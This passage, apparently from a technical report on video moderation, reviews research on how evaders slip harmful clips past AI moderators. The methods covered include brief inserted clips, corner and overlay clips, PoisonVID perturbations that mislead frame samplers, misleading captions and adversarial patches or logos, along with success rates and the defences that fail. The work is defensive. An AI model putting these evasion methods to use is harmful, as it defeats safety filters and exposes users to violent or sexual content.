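| Independent random frames | 58% | 58% | No guarantee; 136 for a 99% chance |
| Even spacing, random offset | 47% | 47% | 30 |
| One random frame per interval | 49% | 54% | 60 |

A random offset works better against a single short clip, but one random frame per interval is safer against regularly spaced insertions like those Hosseini and colleagues used. For example, a one-minute video at 25 frames a second might have a harmless image inserted at the same point in every second. A system that takes one frame per second with a random offset has a 4% chance of landing on the inserted image every time, in which case all 60 sampled frames are harmless. If it instead chooses a new random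 position in each second, it samples 2.4 inserted images on average, and the other frames show the real content.

As with perturbations, evaders can beat random sampling by trying again, which doesn't work against the guaranteed spacing. If each upload has a 47% chance of being missed and the platform chooses new positions every time, the chance that at least one of five copies gets through is about 96%. Hash matching can help once the classifier has caught one copy.

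Checking more frames takes more computation. A classifier that accepts one image at a time needs a forward pass for each frame, and running it on several masked copies of every frame would multiply the number of passes by the number of copies. A vision-language model can take many frames in one forward pass, but each added frame makes the pass larger. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL turns every two frames of an 896 by 512 video into 448 visual tokens, the units of image data that the language part processes. At that rate, 16 frames produce 3,584 tokens, 32 produce 7,168 and 136 produce 30,464.

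Denser sampling doesn't help when the evader has altered every frame. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* tested perturbations designed to make the model describe different content. By the strictest measure, the main attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 63% as the sampling rate rose from 0.5 to 4 frames a second.

### Harm that no single frame shows

Even checking every frame can miss an action that is harmful only as a sequence. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker on short AI-generated videos of 97 frames. The checker examined 8 frames and blocked a video if any of them looked unsafe. Each prompt described a harmful action made up of innocent-looking stages, and was used to generate four videos. For 32.7% of the prompts, the checker passed at least one video that a model given the frames in order classified as harmful.

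About a third of the videos that got through contained an unsafe frame that the checker had not sampled, so checking all 97 frames would have caught them. In the rest, every frame passed on its own. If s(f) is the harm score of frame f, a checker of this kind uses only the highest score:

video score = the largest s(f) over all frames

Shuffling the frames doesn't change the largest score, so the checker must give the same answer for a harmful video and a meaningless shuffled version of it. But in a test, 110 participants chose to block 70.6% of the videos that had passed and only 16.0% of the shuffled versions.

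These videos were newly generated, so the proportions may be quite different for real footage that an evader has edited. But checkers that ignore frame order have the same limitation on uploads. Sampling more frames helps when at least one frame looks harmful by itself. Otherwise, the platform needs a model that uses frame order, and frames close enough together to show the action.

### What happened when researchers inserted harmful clips

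Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the 4-second example most directly, in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*. They took 200 ordinary videos from a public dataset and collected ten harmful clips for each of three categories: violence, crime and pornography. For each category, they replaced 4 seconds of every video, at a random position, with one of the ten clips. They then asked five openly available models directly whether each video contained violence, crime or pornography, and counted a "no" as a miss.

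Their examples run from about a minute and a half to just over two and a half minutes, so the calculation for a 120-second video is a reasonable comparison. The table compares the results with the misses that sampling alone would cause in a video of that length, based on the sampling settings Cao and colleagues list for each model.

| Model | Frames sampled | Misses expected from sampling alone | Violence missed | Crime missed | Pornography missed | Average missed |
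|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, 7B | 1 per second | 0% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 7B | 4 to 64 | 0% to 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 32B | 4 to 64 | 0% to 93% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 93% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 8 or 16 | 52% to 79% | 98% | 94% | 100% | 97% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 16, chosen by similarity | Not comparable | 95% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The models missed between 93% and 100% of the inserted clips on average, which is more than frame sampling alone can explain. The clearest case is LLaVA-Video, which answered "no" for 95% of the videos even though sampling one frame per second should give it about four frames of every clip. VideoLLaMA2 would miss 79% through sampling alone even at its lower setting, but it missed 97%. The two LLaVA-NeXT models are harder to judge because a setting of only four frames would by itself account for 93%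 of misses.

In a simulation, Cao and colleagues inserted a segment at a random point in a 2,000-frame video, 10,000 times for each setting, and counted how many of the sampled frames came from it. When 16 frames were sampled, a segment shorter than 6% of the video never appeared in more than one of them. A model may therefore receive one harmful frame and 15 harmless ones, and still answer "no". They also put harmful material in a corner of every frame or transparently over the whole picture, so that every sampled frame contained it, and the models still missed most of it.

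The results are a limited guide to deployed moderation. With only ten clips per category, one clip that a model cannot recognise affects about 20 of the 200 videos. The researchers also did not first remove clips that the models would have missed on their own, so the percentages are not attack success rates. All five models were general-purpose and small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, and a platform's own classifier, trained on its policies, may do better. But the question named the exact type of harm, which should have made the task easier than ordinary moderation.

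### How evaders can mislead prompt-guided sampling

Prompt-guided sampling helps against ordinary inserted clips, because a question about violence should lead the sampler to violent frames. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) repeated the 4-second test with six models and three prompt-guided samplers: Tang and colleagues' method, *FRAG*, and Differential Keyframe Selection (DKS), which also avoids choosing frames that resemble each other. Each sampler chose 32 frames. *FRAG* reduced the average share of missed clips from about 90% under uniform sampling to 17%.

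The same paper introduces an attack called PoisonVID, which targets the relevance score. The evader perturbs the harmful clip so that a public scoring model rates the frames as irrelevant to descriptions of what they show, though people can still recognise the event. The sampler then ranks these frames low and selects others, so the main model may never receive the evidence. The evader doesn't need access to the platform's system, because many samplers use public scoring models and a perturbation made for one can transfer to another.

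| Sampler | Ordinary harmful clips missed | Clips with the PoisonVID perturbation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 90% | 97% |
| DKS | 42% | 91% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 30% | 89% |
| *FRAG* | 17% | 91% |

The perturbation removed nearly all the benefit of prompt guidance. The figures for ordinary clips are probably optimistic as well, because the researchers gave each sampler a description of the harmful clip to search for, and a real moderator doesn't know in advance what the clip shows.

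To test whether the attack worked through frame selection, Cao and colleagues counted how many of a clip's four candidate frames each sampler kept in 48 videos. Uniform sampling kept an average of 0.92 frames with or without the perturbation, because it doesn't score frames. Tang and colleagues' method kept 1.69 without the perturbation and 0.71 with it, which supports frame selection as the explanation for that sampler. The explanation fits DKS poorly. In similar small tests, the perturbation removed none of the harmful frames that DKS selected, yet in the main experiment the miss rate under DKS rose from 42% to 91%. The perturbation probably also made the harmful frames harder for the models to recognise.

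The uniform-sampling result is further evidence of suppression. An average of 0.92 means that a harmful frame reached the model in roughly nine videos out of ten, yet in a related test on 24 videos, Qwen3-VL missed the harm in 87.5% of them under uniform sampling. That sample is small, but the gap is too large for omission to be the main cause of the misses.

Choosing frames by relevance score can also fail without an attack when the sample is small. When Tang and colleagues' method selected 16 of about 136 candidate frames, it kept no harmful frames, even from unperturbed clips. Uniform sampling would be expected to keep one harmful frame in about every two videos.

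Ordinary video processing weakens PoisonVID. Platforms re-encode uploads, often at several resolutions, which damages the fine detail of the perturbation. In a test with Tang and colleagues' sampler, reducing the videos to 360 lines cut the share of missed clips from 94% to 46%. An evader who expected this could account for re-encoding when computing the perturbation, so 46% may understate the risk. Of the seven defences that the researchers tried on one model with DKS, averaging the scores of several different scoring models worked best, lowering the misses from 93% to about 78%.

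Cleaning up the sampled frames is even less promising, since it cannot recover frames the sampler discarded. Zhu and colleagues tested 11 such defences on five models, using only videos that had got past the undefended model. The videos included PoisonVID, ordinary inserted clips, and harmful material present in every frame. In most combinations, the defences caught fewer than 10% of the videos.

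Cao and colleagues recommend varying the number of selected frames unpredictably, checking a random sample of the discarded ones, and running a separate harm filter that doesn't share the sampler's scoring model. They also suggest logging relevance scores so that a sudden collapse is visible later. All of these measures are based on the assumption that an uploader can influence the score.

The safest use of relevance scores is to add frames to a sample that already covers the whole video. In the two-minute example, a platform could always take 31 evenly spaced frames and add the 16 with the highest relevance, for a total of 47. An evader who suppressed the scores could then remove only the extra frames. Tang and colleagues' option of taking the best frame from each interval can give the same protection if the intervals are at most 2 seconds long, because a 4-second clip then always fills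 at least one interval completely, and the sampler has to choose a harmful frame from it whatever the scores are. This takes 60 frames, and the scoring model must receive at least one candidate from every interval.

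## Harmful content that is sampled but still missed

A model can miss harm even in the frames it receives, as LLaVA-Video did with most of the clips Cao and colleagues inserted. This can happen when the model encodes the frame, compresses the result, or combines the picture with text.

### From a sampled frame to an answer

The system first shrinks each sampled frame to a fixed size. An image encoder then divides the frame into small squares and turns each one into a visual token, a list of roughly a thousand numbers. For example, an encoder that divides a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels produces 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. An object 120 pixels wide in a frame originally 1,920 pixels wide would be narrower than one square after shrinking.

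A small network called a connector or projector converts the visual tokens into a form that the language part can use. The language part then processes them together with the question and produces an answer. It accepts only a limited number of tokens, B. With N frames, P tokens per frame and L tokens of text, the system has to keep within:

N × P + L ≤ B

At 196 tokens each, 32 frames produce 6,272 tokens. Many video models reduce this number, a step called token compression, before passing the tokens to their language model.

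According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, Gemini 3 models by default use about 1,120 tokens for a still image but only 70 for a video frame, so the same picture gets 16 times as many tokens when a customer submits it as a photograph. Customers can raise the video setting to 280 tokens per frame, which Google says is necessary only for reading dense text or small details. But a platform checking unknown uploads can't tell in advance which videos contain a small harmful detail.

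### What pooling does to a small region

A common form of compression, average pooling, replaces each block of four neighbouring tokens with their average:

pooled token = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄) / 4

Pooling reduces a 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7, leaving 49 of the 196 tokens. Suppose harmful content fills a corner region of 3 by 3 squares. Nine tokens describe only that region before pooling, but only one does afterwards. Two more are half background, and a fourth is three-quarters background. The region still covers 4.6% of the picture, but the model has far less detail from which to recognise it.

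Smaller objects can be harder to detect after pooling. If a weapon fills one square and its token has a "weapon" signal of 8, while the three neighbouring tokens have 0, the pooled token has a signal of 2. An object that fills a block of 2 by 2 squares keeps its full signal of 8 if it lines up with the pooling grid. If it is shifted by one square both horizontally and vertically, its signal is split across four pooled tokens, each with a signal of 2. Moving an object slightly can therefore change whether the model detects it.

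Real tokens contain much more than one signal, and developers can train a model to use pooled tokens well. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared image data from before and after the connector by using each to search for photographs of the same bird species. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 tokens, yet the share of searches with a correct match in the top five fell from 21.8% before the connector to 17.2% after it. Qwen2.5-VL merges 576 tokens into 144, and its share rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. So compression doesn't always make an image harder to identify, but a bird that fills much of a photograph is an easier case than a small object in a corner.

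Compression can also make perturbations more effective. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) found that models became more vulnerable as they kept fewer tokens. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that some perturbed images mislead a model only when compression is on. A platform should therefore test its model with the same compression it uses in deployment.

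### Picture-in-picture and transparent overlays

Cao and colleagues tested suppression with two kinds of edited video, both with harmful content in every frame. In the picture-in-picture test, a small harmful clip played in the bottom-right corner. In the overlay test, a semi-transparent harmful clip covered the whole frame. The researchers chose settings that let people clearly recognise the harmful content. They used the same videos, harmful clips, models and questions as in their test of inserted clips. The table gives the percentage of videos for which each model wrongly answered "no".

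| Model | Corner: violence | Corner: crime | Corner: pornography | Overlay: violence | Overlay: crime | Overlay: pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, 7B | 100% | 95% | 74% | 92% | 68% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 7B | 97% | 74% | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 32B | 98% | 73% | 65% | 90% | 61% | 78% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 95% | 84% | 99% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 96% | 97% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

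On average, the models missed 87% of the corner clips and 89% of the overlays. The LLaVA models did better on pornographic corner clips. Cao and colleagues attribute this to a technique that processes images at higher resolution, which preserves more spatial detail.

The researchers then tested LLaVA-Video on 50 videos, varying the size of the corner clip. Its miss rate fell below 20% in all three categories only when the clip filled a quarter of the frame. This supports the idea that the model can recognise much of the material but misses it when it is small. Results for crime were less consistent. The model still missed some crime clips that filled most or all of the frame, so some of those misses must have a cause other than size.

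Making the overlay more opaque helped two models slightly and the other three hardly at all. Pooling is a less obvious explanation here because an overlay covers the whole frame. Cao and colleagues attribute the misses to how models combine images with text, but the encoder may also be poor at separating two scenes that occupy the same squares of the image.

Even correct "yes" answers were sometimes poorly founded. When the researchers asked for the time, position and nature of the harm, the model didn't give the right time range in any of the published examples, and in several it gave times after the end of the video. Many of its descriptions matched harmless parts of the original footage or nothing in the video. A platform that sends a flagged video to a human reviewer shouldn't limit the review to the time range the model gives.

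### Evidence that the language part fails to use

Cao and colleagues also compared LLaVA-Video with its own image encoder, SigLIP. They took 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos per category and classified each one twice, directly from the encoder's output and with the full model. Both methods did well on harmless videos, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones. The encoder's output must therefore have contained evidence that did not affect the full model's answer. However, the experiment covered only one model and did not separate the effect of pooling from that of the language model.

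Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used ordinary visual tasks to look more closely at the language part. When they used the DINOv2 encoder directly to judge which of two objects was closer to the camera, it was right 88.7% of the time. A vision-language model built on the same encoder scored 65.3%, and it still scored 59.7% with a blank image, so the picture improved its score only a little. The researchers also tested the visual data at successive layers of the models and found that the information needed for the tasks was mostly still there, but the language part did not use it.

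Li and colleagues attribute more of the loss to the connector than Fu and colleagues. The findings are compatible, because Fu and colleagues mainly studied models that do not compress their tokens. A video model that pools its tokens can lose small details before the frame reaches the language part, and then fail to use some of what remains.

A language model learns from text which answers are likely, and most videos contain no crime, so "no" is usually a good guess. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) similarly found that many models tested on optical illusions kept the same answer after the researchers changed the picture so that the correct answer was different. But the language part can also help. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual processing in three models and found that the language part could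 largely make up for it. Training the language part further may therefore reduce suppression, and in most of Fu and colleagues' tasks it improved accuracy more than retraining the encoder or the connector.

Text that comes with a video can also mislead a moderation model. Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, paired unaltered short videos with misleading descriptions, which reversed more than 90% of the moderation decisions of most models they tested. Captions and transcripts are useful evidence, but a platform also needs at least one check that uses only the picture.

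### Cleaning the frames before classification

One of the best-known methods of cleaning an image before classification, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. DiffPure first mixes noise into the upload:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × random noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. Enough noise hides a perturbation while leaving the main shapes visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, filling in plausible detail, and passes the result to the classifier.

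The DiffPure paper reported that a classifier using the method correctly classified 70.64% of perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) says that later evaluations with stronger attacks reduced this to about 46%. In another test, the random noise was fixed so that the attacker could compute an exact perturbation, and accuracy fell to 16.8%. A platform can keep its noise secret, so 46% is probably the more realistic figure for one attempt, but an evader who can try many times may succeed more often.

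Liu and Wei also found that cleaning does not restore the original picture. In one test, cleaning increased the distance between the altered image and the original from 1.08 to 3.64. Much of the apparent protection came from randomness, which made it harder for the attacker to find the right direction for the perturbation.

Simpler cleaning methods also become less effective when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy on perturbed pages was 40% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

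DiffPure is also slow. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffPure made classification 43 to 74 times slower in tests on two video classifiers. The paper's own cleaning method made classification 1.7 to 4.4 times slower.

All these methods assume that the evader has added something artificial to the frame. A corner clip or an overlay is ordinary footage, so there may be no perturbation to remove. A cleaning method that smooths away fine detail can also remove evidence of harm.

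### The DEFTEVAL study

In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the largest test so far of whether cleaning helps video models find hidden harmful content. They used their framework, DEFTEVAL, to test every combination of five models, eleven defences, five attacks and three categories of harm (crime, pornography and violence). This gave 825 combinations, or cells, with 100 videos in each. Every model received 32 frames per video.

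Three of the attacks were omission attacks: ordinary inserted clips, and PoisonVID used against two prompt-guided samplers. The other two were suppression attacks, one with corner clips and one with overlays. The eleven defences fall into five groups:

| Type of defence | Methods tested | What it does to the sampled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ComDefend, DiffPure, Quilting, SuperRes | Rebuilds each frame with a trained network or from clean image fragments |
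| Compression and denoising | ICC, PIXD, TVM | Reduces fine detail |
| Random changes | RAND | Resizes each frame and adds a border, both at random |
| Patch removal | LGS, PAD | Looks for a suspicious region and smooths or removes it |
| Video cleaning | VideoPure | Cleans all the frames together, using the motion between them |

Masked-input ensembling was not among the eleven, so the study gives no direct evidence for or against it. Like them, it cannot recover a frame the sampler skipped.

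Every video had already got past the undefended model, so the detection rate is the share that the model caught after a defence had processed the frames. It averaged 4.9% for omission attacks and 3.0% for suppression attacks, in which every frame contains harmful content. One likely reason for the lower rate is that suppression attacks use small corner clips or faint overlays, whereas any harmful frame left in the sample after an omission attack shows the harm at full size.

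The choice of model explained 25.4% of the variance in detection rates between cells, the category of harm 9.4%, the type of attack 7.9% and the choice of defence only 3.1%. The remaining 54.2% came from particular combinations of these factors and from chance. A platform would usually gain more by changing its model than by changing its defence.

The choice of defence can matter a lot in particular cases even when its average effect is small. The 32-billion-parameter LLaVA model caught 42% of pornographic corner clips after PAD had processed the frames, but only 5% after SuperRes had. The weakest model caught almost nothing with any defence, which also lowers the share of variance that the defences can explain.

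Cleaning often removed some of the evidence the classifier needed. To test whether it made harmful content easier to recognise, Zhu and colleagues used SigLIP to compare the frames with written descriptions of the harm. In the suppression tests, the match became 18% weaker after DiffPure and 29% weaker after VideoPure. Across all eleven defences and both kinds of attack, the largest improvement was 1.3%.

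The study tested only harmful videos, so it could not measure the false positive rate. It counted refusals to answer as detections. All five models are openly available and date from 2024 or 2025, so newer commercial systems may do better. Several of the researchers had helped design the attacks, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Removing token compression

To test whether compression caused some of the misses, Zhu and colleagues removed or reduced it. In the LLaVA models, they removed the averaging of 2 by 2 blocks. ShareGPT4Video arranges all 32 frames in one large picture, so they had it process that picture in more detail. They ran the test only on corner clips and overlays, with DiffPure and PAD, the two defences that had worked best against them.

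Average detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The table shows each model's change in percentage points and its average detection rate in the main study.

| Model | Average detection in the main study | Change for crime | Change for pornography | Change for violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, 32B | 8.2% | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |
| LLaVA-Video, 7B | 2.4% | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
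| ShareGPT4Video | 2.0% | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 7B | 0.1% | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |

Compression therefore causes some of the suppression, but not all of it, because the models still missed 89% of the videos without compression. About 70% of the total gain came from two models. The results combine corner clips with overlays, so they don't show whether corner clips or overlays benefited more. The test included no harmless videos, so it can't rule out that some of the gain came from models answering "yes" more often in general.

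### Why the models caught more sexual content

The ten highest detection rates in DEFTEVAL were all for pornography. Zhu and colleagues explain that one frame is often enough to identify explicit sexual content, whereas recognizing violence and crime depends more on seeing what happens over time. A still of two people grappling might show an assault or a game. In a two-minute video, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost 4 seconds apart, too far apart to show how a blow begins and lands.

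The compression test fits this explanation. Removing compression adds detail to each frame but no extra frames, and on average it raised detection by 11.2 percentage points for pornography, 5.7 for crime and 1.8 for violence. VideoPure, the only defence designed for video, recovered 7.3% of the pornographic videos but only 1.6% of the crime videos and 1.4% of the violent ones. It estimates motion between neighbouring frames, and the sampled frames were too far apart for those estimates to be very meaningful.

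These figures may overstate the advantage for sexual content, because DEFTEVAL counted each refusal as a detection, and models trained to avoid explicit material may refuse to discuss it. In Cao and colleagues' overlay test, the models missed 93% of pornography and 82% of crime, the reverse of the DEFTEVAL pattern. A platform should therefore measure detection for each category on its own system.

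### Checking frames outside the video model

The simplest remedy is to send a few full-resolution frames to an image model. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the frames at random. If a corner clip plays throughout the video, every frame contains it, so even one frame gives the image model a chance to find it. Detecting a short inserted clip still requires closely spaced frames.

At Gemini's default settings, 32 video frames use 2,240 tokens, and four stills would add 4,480, for a total of 6,720. Raising all 32 frames to the high setting instead would use 8,960. In the GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* comparison, processing a day of one television news channel cost $4.55 at low resolution and $13.45 at high resolution. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* describes a mode Google has introduced in which Gemini can search a video and look again at chosen segments. This could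 help with suspicious segments, but only if the first look turns up a reason to return to them.

A platform can make small content larger by cutting a frame into tiles and enlarging each to the model's input size. In the earlier example, harmful content filled 3 by 3 squares of a 14 by 14 grid, or 4.6% of the frame. If the platform divides the frame into nine equal tiles, the content fills about 41% of the corner tile. LLaVA-Video became fairly reliable when the harmful clip filled 25% of the picture, so tiling might make the content large enough for that model to detect fairly reliably.

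The same content could also lie across the border between two tiles, so the tiles have to overlap by at least the width of the content. With 16 overlapping tiles in a four-by-four grid, at least one tile contains all of the content, which fills about 27% of that tile. This takes 16 extra forward passes per frame. Tiles also remove context, so the platform should still check the whole frame.

Enlarged tiles are less promising for overlays, which already cover the whole frame. A smaller copy of the frame might work better. *SemVink* (2025) found that shrinking optical illusions let vision-language models recognise the hidden content, because fine background detail no longer obscured it. None of these studies tested this on harmful overlays, but checking a smaller copy takes little compute.

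Another option is to run a separate image classifier beside the video model. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) notes that large generative models do worse at classification than smaller models such as CLIP and SigLIP. The video model already runs its image encoder on every sampled frame, so a small classifier can use the encoder's output before compression with little extra compute. This classifier avoids both the pooling and the influence of the text.

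Such a classifier could score each token separately and flag the video if any score is high enough, which would help it find small regions. But 32 frames of 196 tokens make 6,272 tokens, and an error on any one of them could flag a harmless video. If the classifier wrongly flagged one token in 100,000, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 6% of harmless videos. The platform would need a very strict threshold, or a rule that several neighbouring tokens must have high scores.

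Attackers can also craft perturbations against the extra classifier, especially if it uses a public encoder such as ordinary CLIP. An adversarially trained encoder would be safer but would produce more false positives.

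## Adversarial patches and the masks that cover them

### How a patch differs from a perturbation

A perturbation changes every pixel slightly, whereas an adversarial patch changes a few pixels as much as the evader likes. The earlier example of a 224 by 224 image shows how a few can be enough. Each brightness level of change in one colour value moved the gap between "Yes" and "No" by 0.00002 points. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains only 3,072 of the 150,528 values, about 2%, but the evader can set each one anywhere from 0 to 255. If the values move by 127 levels on average, all in the useful direction, the gap moves by:

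3,072 × 127 × 0.00002 ≈ 7.8 points

A change of 3 points was enough to lower the score from 0.95 to 0.5. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a pixel's effect stays proportional to its change, which isn't true for changes this large.

Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google introduced adversarial patches in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They computed a single patch over many photographs, varying its position, size and rotation, so that it would also work in scenes they had not used. In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the patch on the table as a printed sticker, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

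Most perturbations work only on the image they were computed for. A patch like the one Brown and colleagues made works on many images, so one skilled person can make it and others can copy it. But a general-purpose patch has to be larger. They found that theirs covered far more of the picture than a change fitted to one known image and one known model. When they tried it on a phone app whose model they had not seen, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the photograph.

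### Why a small region can decide the output

Brown and colleagues suggest that adversarial patches work because of how developers train image classifiers. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the model learns to pick out the most striking object. The patch is more striking to the model than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective than the patch.

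This explanation applies to a moderation classifier that gives each image a single label. Many moderation classifiers score every category separately, so a toaster in the picture need not lower the violence score. To evade these classifiers, the patch has to reduce the violence score directly.

A small patch can cancel the evidence from the rest of an image because most networks don't limit how much one region contributes. Suppose a model divides the image into 196 squares and adds up the evidence for "unsafe". A fight fills 40 squares, each contributing 3, for a total of 120. A patch that fills 4 squares cancels all of it if each contributes −30. Ordinary content rarely produces such extreme values, but the evader designs the patch to produce them.

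Developers can build models that limit a patch's influence, for example by capping each region's contribution or by letting each feature depend on only a small part of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best of these designs classified about 55% of unaltered images correctly on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, compared with 80% to 90% for unprotected models. Good classifiers get much of their accuracy from combining distant parts of a picture, which also lets a patch in one corner affect the whole classification.

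### Over, beside or far from the harmful content

An evader gains little by putting a patch over the harmful content, because the patch hides the content from viewers too. Covering the content is also unnecessary. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) notes that the early patch attacks left the main object untouched. Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 images with the patch at random positions, so their success did not depend on one particular position. Because they averaged the results, though, the patch may have worked poorly at some positions.

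An evader can also try several positions for the patch and keep the best. Xiang and colleagues attacked an unprotected vision transformer, a common type of image model, on 1,000 ImageNet images. A patch at one random position was nearly always enough, and the model classified only 1.7% of the images correctly. When the attack tried ten positions and ran for twice as many steps, the model classified none correctly.

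Distance between the patch and the harmful content gives little protection either. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues used patches against an object detector, a model that finds and labels every object separately. The patches cut its average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false detections, from 49.2% to 6.5%. Blanking out exactly the patch's pixels restored it to 43.0%, so the patch was covering very little of what the detector needed, and most of the damage was to objects elsewhere in the picture. Brown and colleagues had expected that a patch would not affect the rest of the picture in this kind of task, which these results contradict.

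### Logos and on-screen comments in videos

A patch of random-looking colours may make viewers suspicious, but many videos already carry logos, captions and watermarks. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) used the viewer comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites as adversarial patches. An ordinary captioning model wrote the comments, and the attack chose only their positions and transparency. The comments covered less than 8% of the picture, but three action-recognition models mislabelled about 90% of the videos they had originally labelled correctly.

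Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, put altered logos in the corners of videos. On Kinetics-400, a collection of clips showing 400 kinds of action, the logos covered about 6% of the picture and made two models mislabel 97% and 95% of the videos. They made the models give one particular wrong label for only 39% and 33%. If a moderation classifier labels videos only "safe" or "unsafe", any wrong label on a harmful video lets it through, so the higher figures are the better guide. If the classifier chooses between many categories of violation and one "no violation" label, the evader needs that one label, so the lower figures may be the better guide.

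In a survey, people rated the videos with altered logos as almost as natural as the originals, and a platform cannot reject every video that has a logo. But these attacks depended on feedback from the model. On Kinetics-400, the logo attack used an average of about 1,600 queries per video against one model and 3,700 against the other, even when any wrong label counted as success. That many queries are practical for a customer of a moderation service that returns confidence scores, but hardly for an ordinary uploader. Both studies used small action-recognition networks, and neither tested a moderation classifier.

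### Finding the patch and erasing it

If software could find the patch, the platform could erase it and classify the rest of the image. *Local Gradients Smoothing* describes an early attempt. Patches usually contain dense, noisy detail, so differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, called gradients, tend to be large inside them. The method uses these differences to estimate which regions are most likely to be adversarial, and smooths only those. In the paper's tests, it worked better than JPEG compression and several other ways of cleaning the whole image.

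Xiang and colleagues cite work by Chiang and colleagues showing that the method was ineffective against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The evader can look for a patch that misleads the classifier and is also smooth enough to escape notice.

Some patches are smooth even though they weren't designed to evade defences. Tang, Cao and colleagues compared their logos with Sparse-RS, an older attack that produces noisier patches. The table shows success rates on Kinetics-400, averaged over attacks that aim for any wrong label and attacks that aim for a particular one. The averages without a defence were calculated from the study's separate rates for these two kinds of attack.

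| Attack and model | No defence | With local gradient smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy patch, C3D | 61.5% | 31.0% |
| Noisy patch, I3D | 55.0% | 22.0% |
| Altered logo, C3D | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Altered logo, I3D | 64.0% | 45.0% |

Smoothing stopped about 50% of the successful noisy patches against C3D and 60% against I3D, but less than a third of the successful logos against either model. An on-screen comment made of ordinary letters would contain even less of the noise that smoothing removes.

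PatchZero uses a trained network to label each pixel as part of a patch or not, then paints the flagged pixels an average colour before the image is classified. It doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape in advance, and the classifier doesn't need retraining. Xu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image. They computed the patches with PGD, the method described earlier for perturbations, and with AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the share of images classified correctly.

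| Defence and target of the attack | No patch | PGD patch | AutoPGD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| PatchZero, patch designed against the classifier only | 81.5% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| PatchZero, patch designed against the classifier and the finder | 81.5% | 55.5% | 70.0% |
| Erasing the patch at its known position | 81.6% | 81.4% | 81.3% |

The last row shows that erasing works almost perfectly if the finder makes no mistakes, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the finder. With PGD, a patch that also targeted the finder increased the loss from 6 percentage points to 26. This weakened PatchZero but did not defeat it, partly because its developers had trained the finder on patches designed to fool it.

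The 55.5% could still be too optimistic. The finder makes a hard yes-or-no decision about each pixel, which gives the attacker no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced that decision with a smooth approximation while computing the patch. A better approximation might produce a stronger attack. Any defence that depends on a finder has this problem, because tests only measure how well the finder handles attacks already tried.

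In moderation, a finder may also erase the evidence instead of a patch, because a harmful clip playing in the corner of an innocent video looks out of place too. This doesn't always happen. In Zhu and colleagues' study, one model still detected many pornographic corner clips after PAD, a defence of this kind, had processed the frames. A platform that uses a finder should also classify the original picture.

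### Covering every possible position

Masked-input ensembling avoids the need for a finder. The defender prepares a set of masks such that any patch up to a stated size is wholly hidden by at least one of them, called a covering mask set. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, express the condition as follows: for every allowed patch region P there is a mask M in the set such that

P ⊙ M = 0

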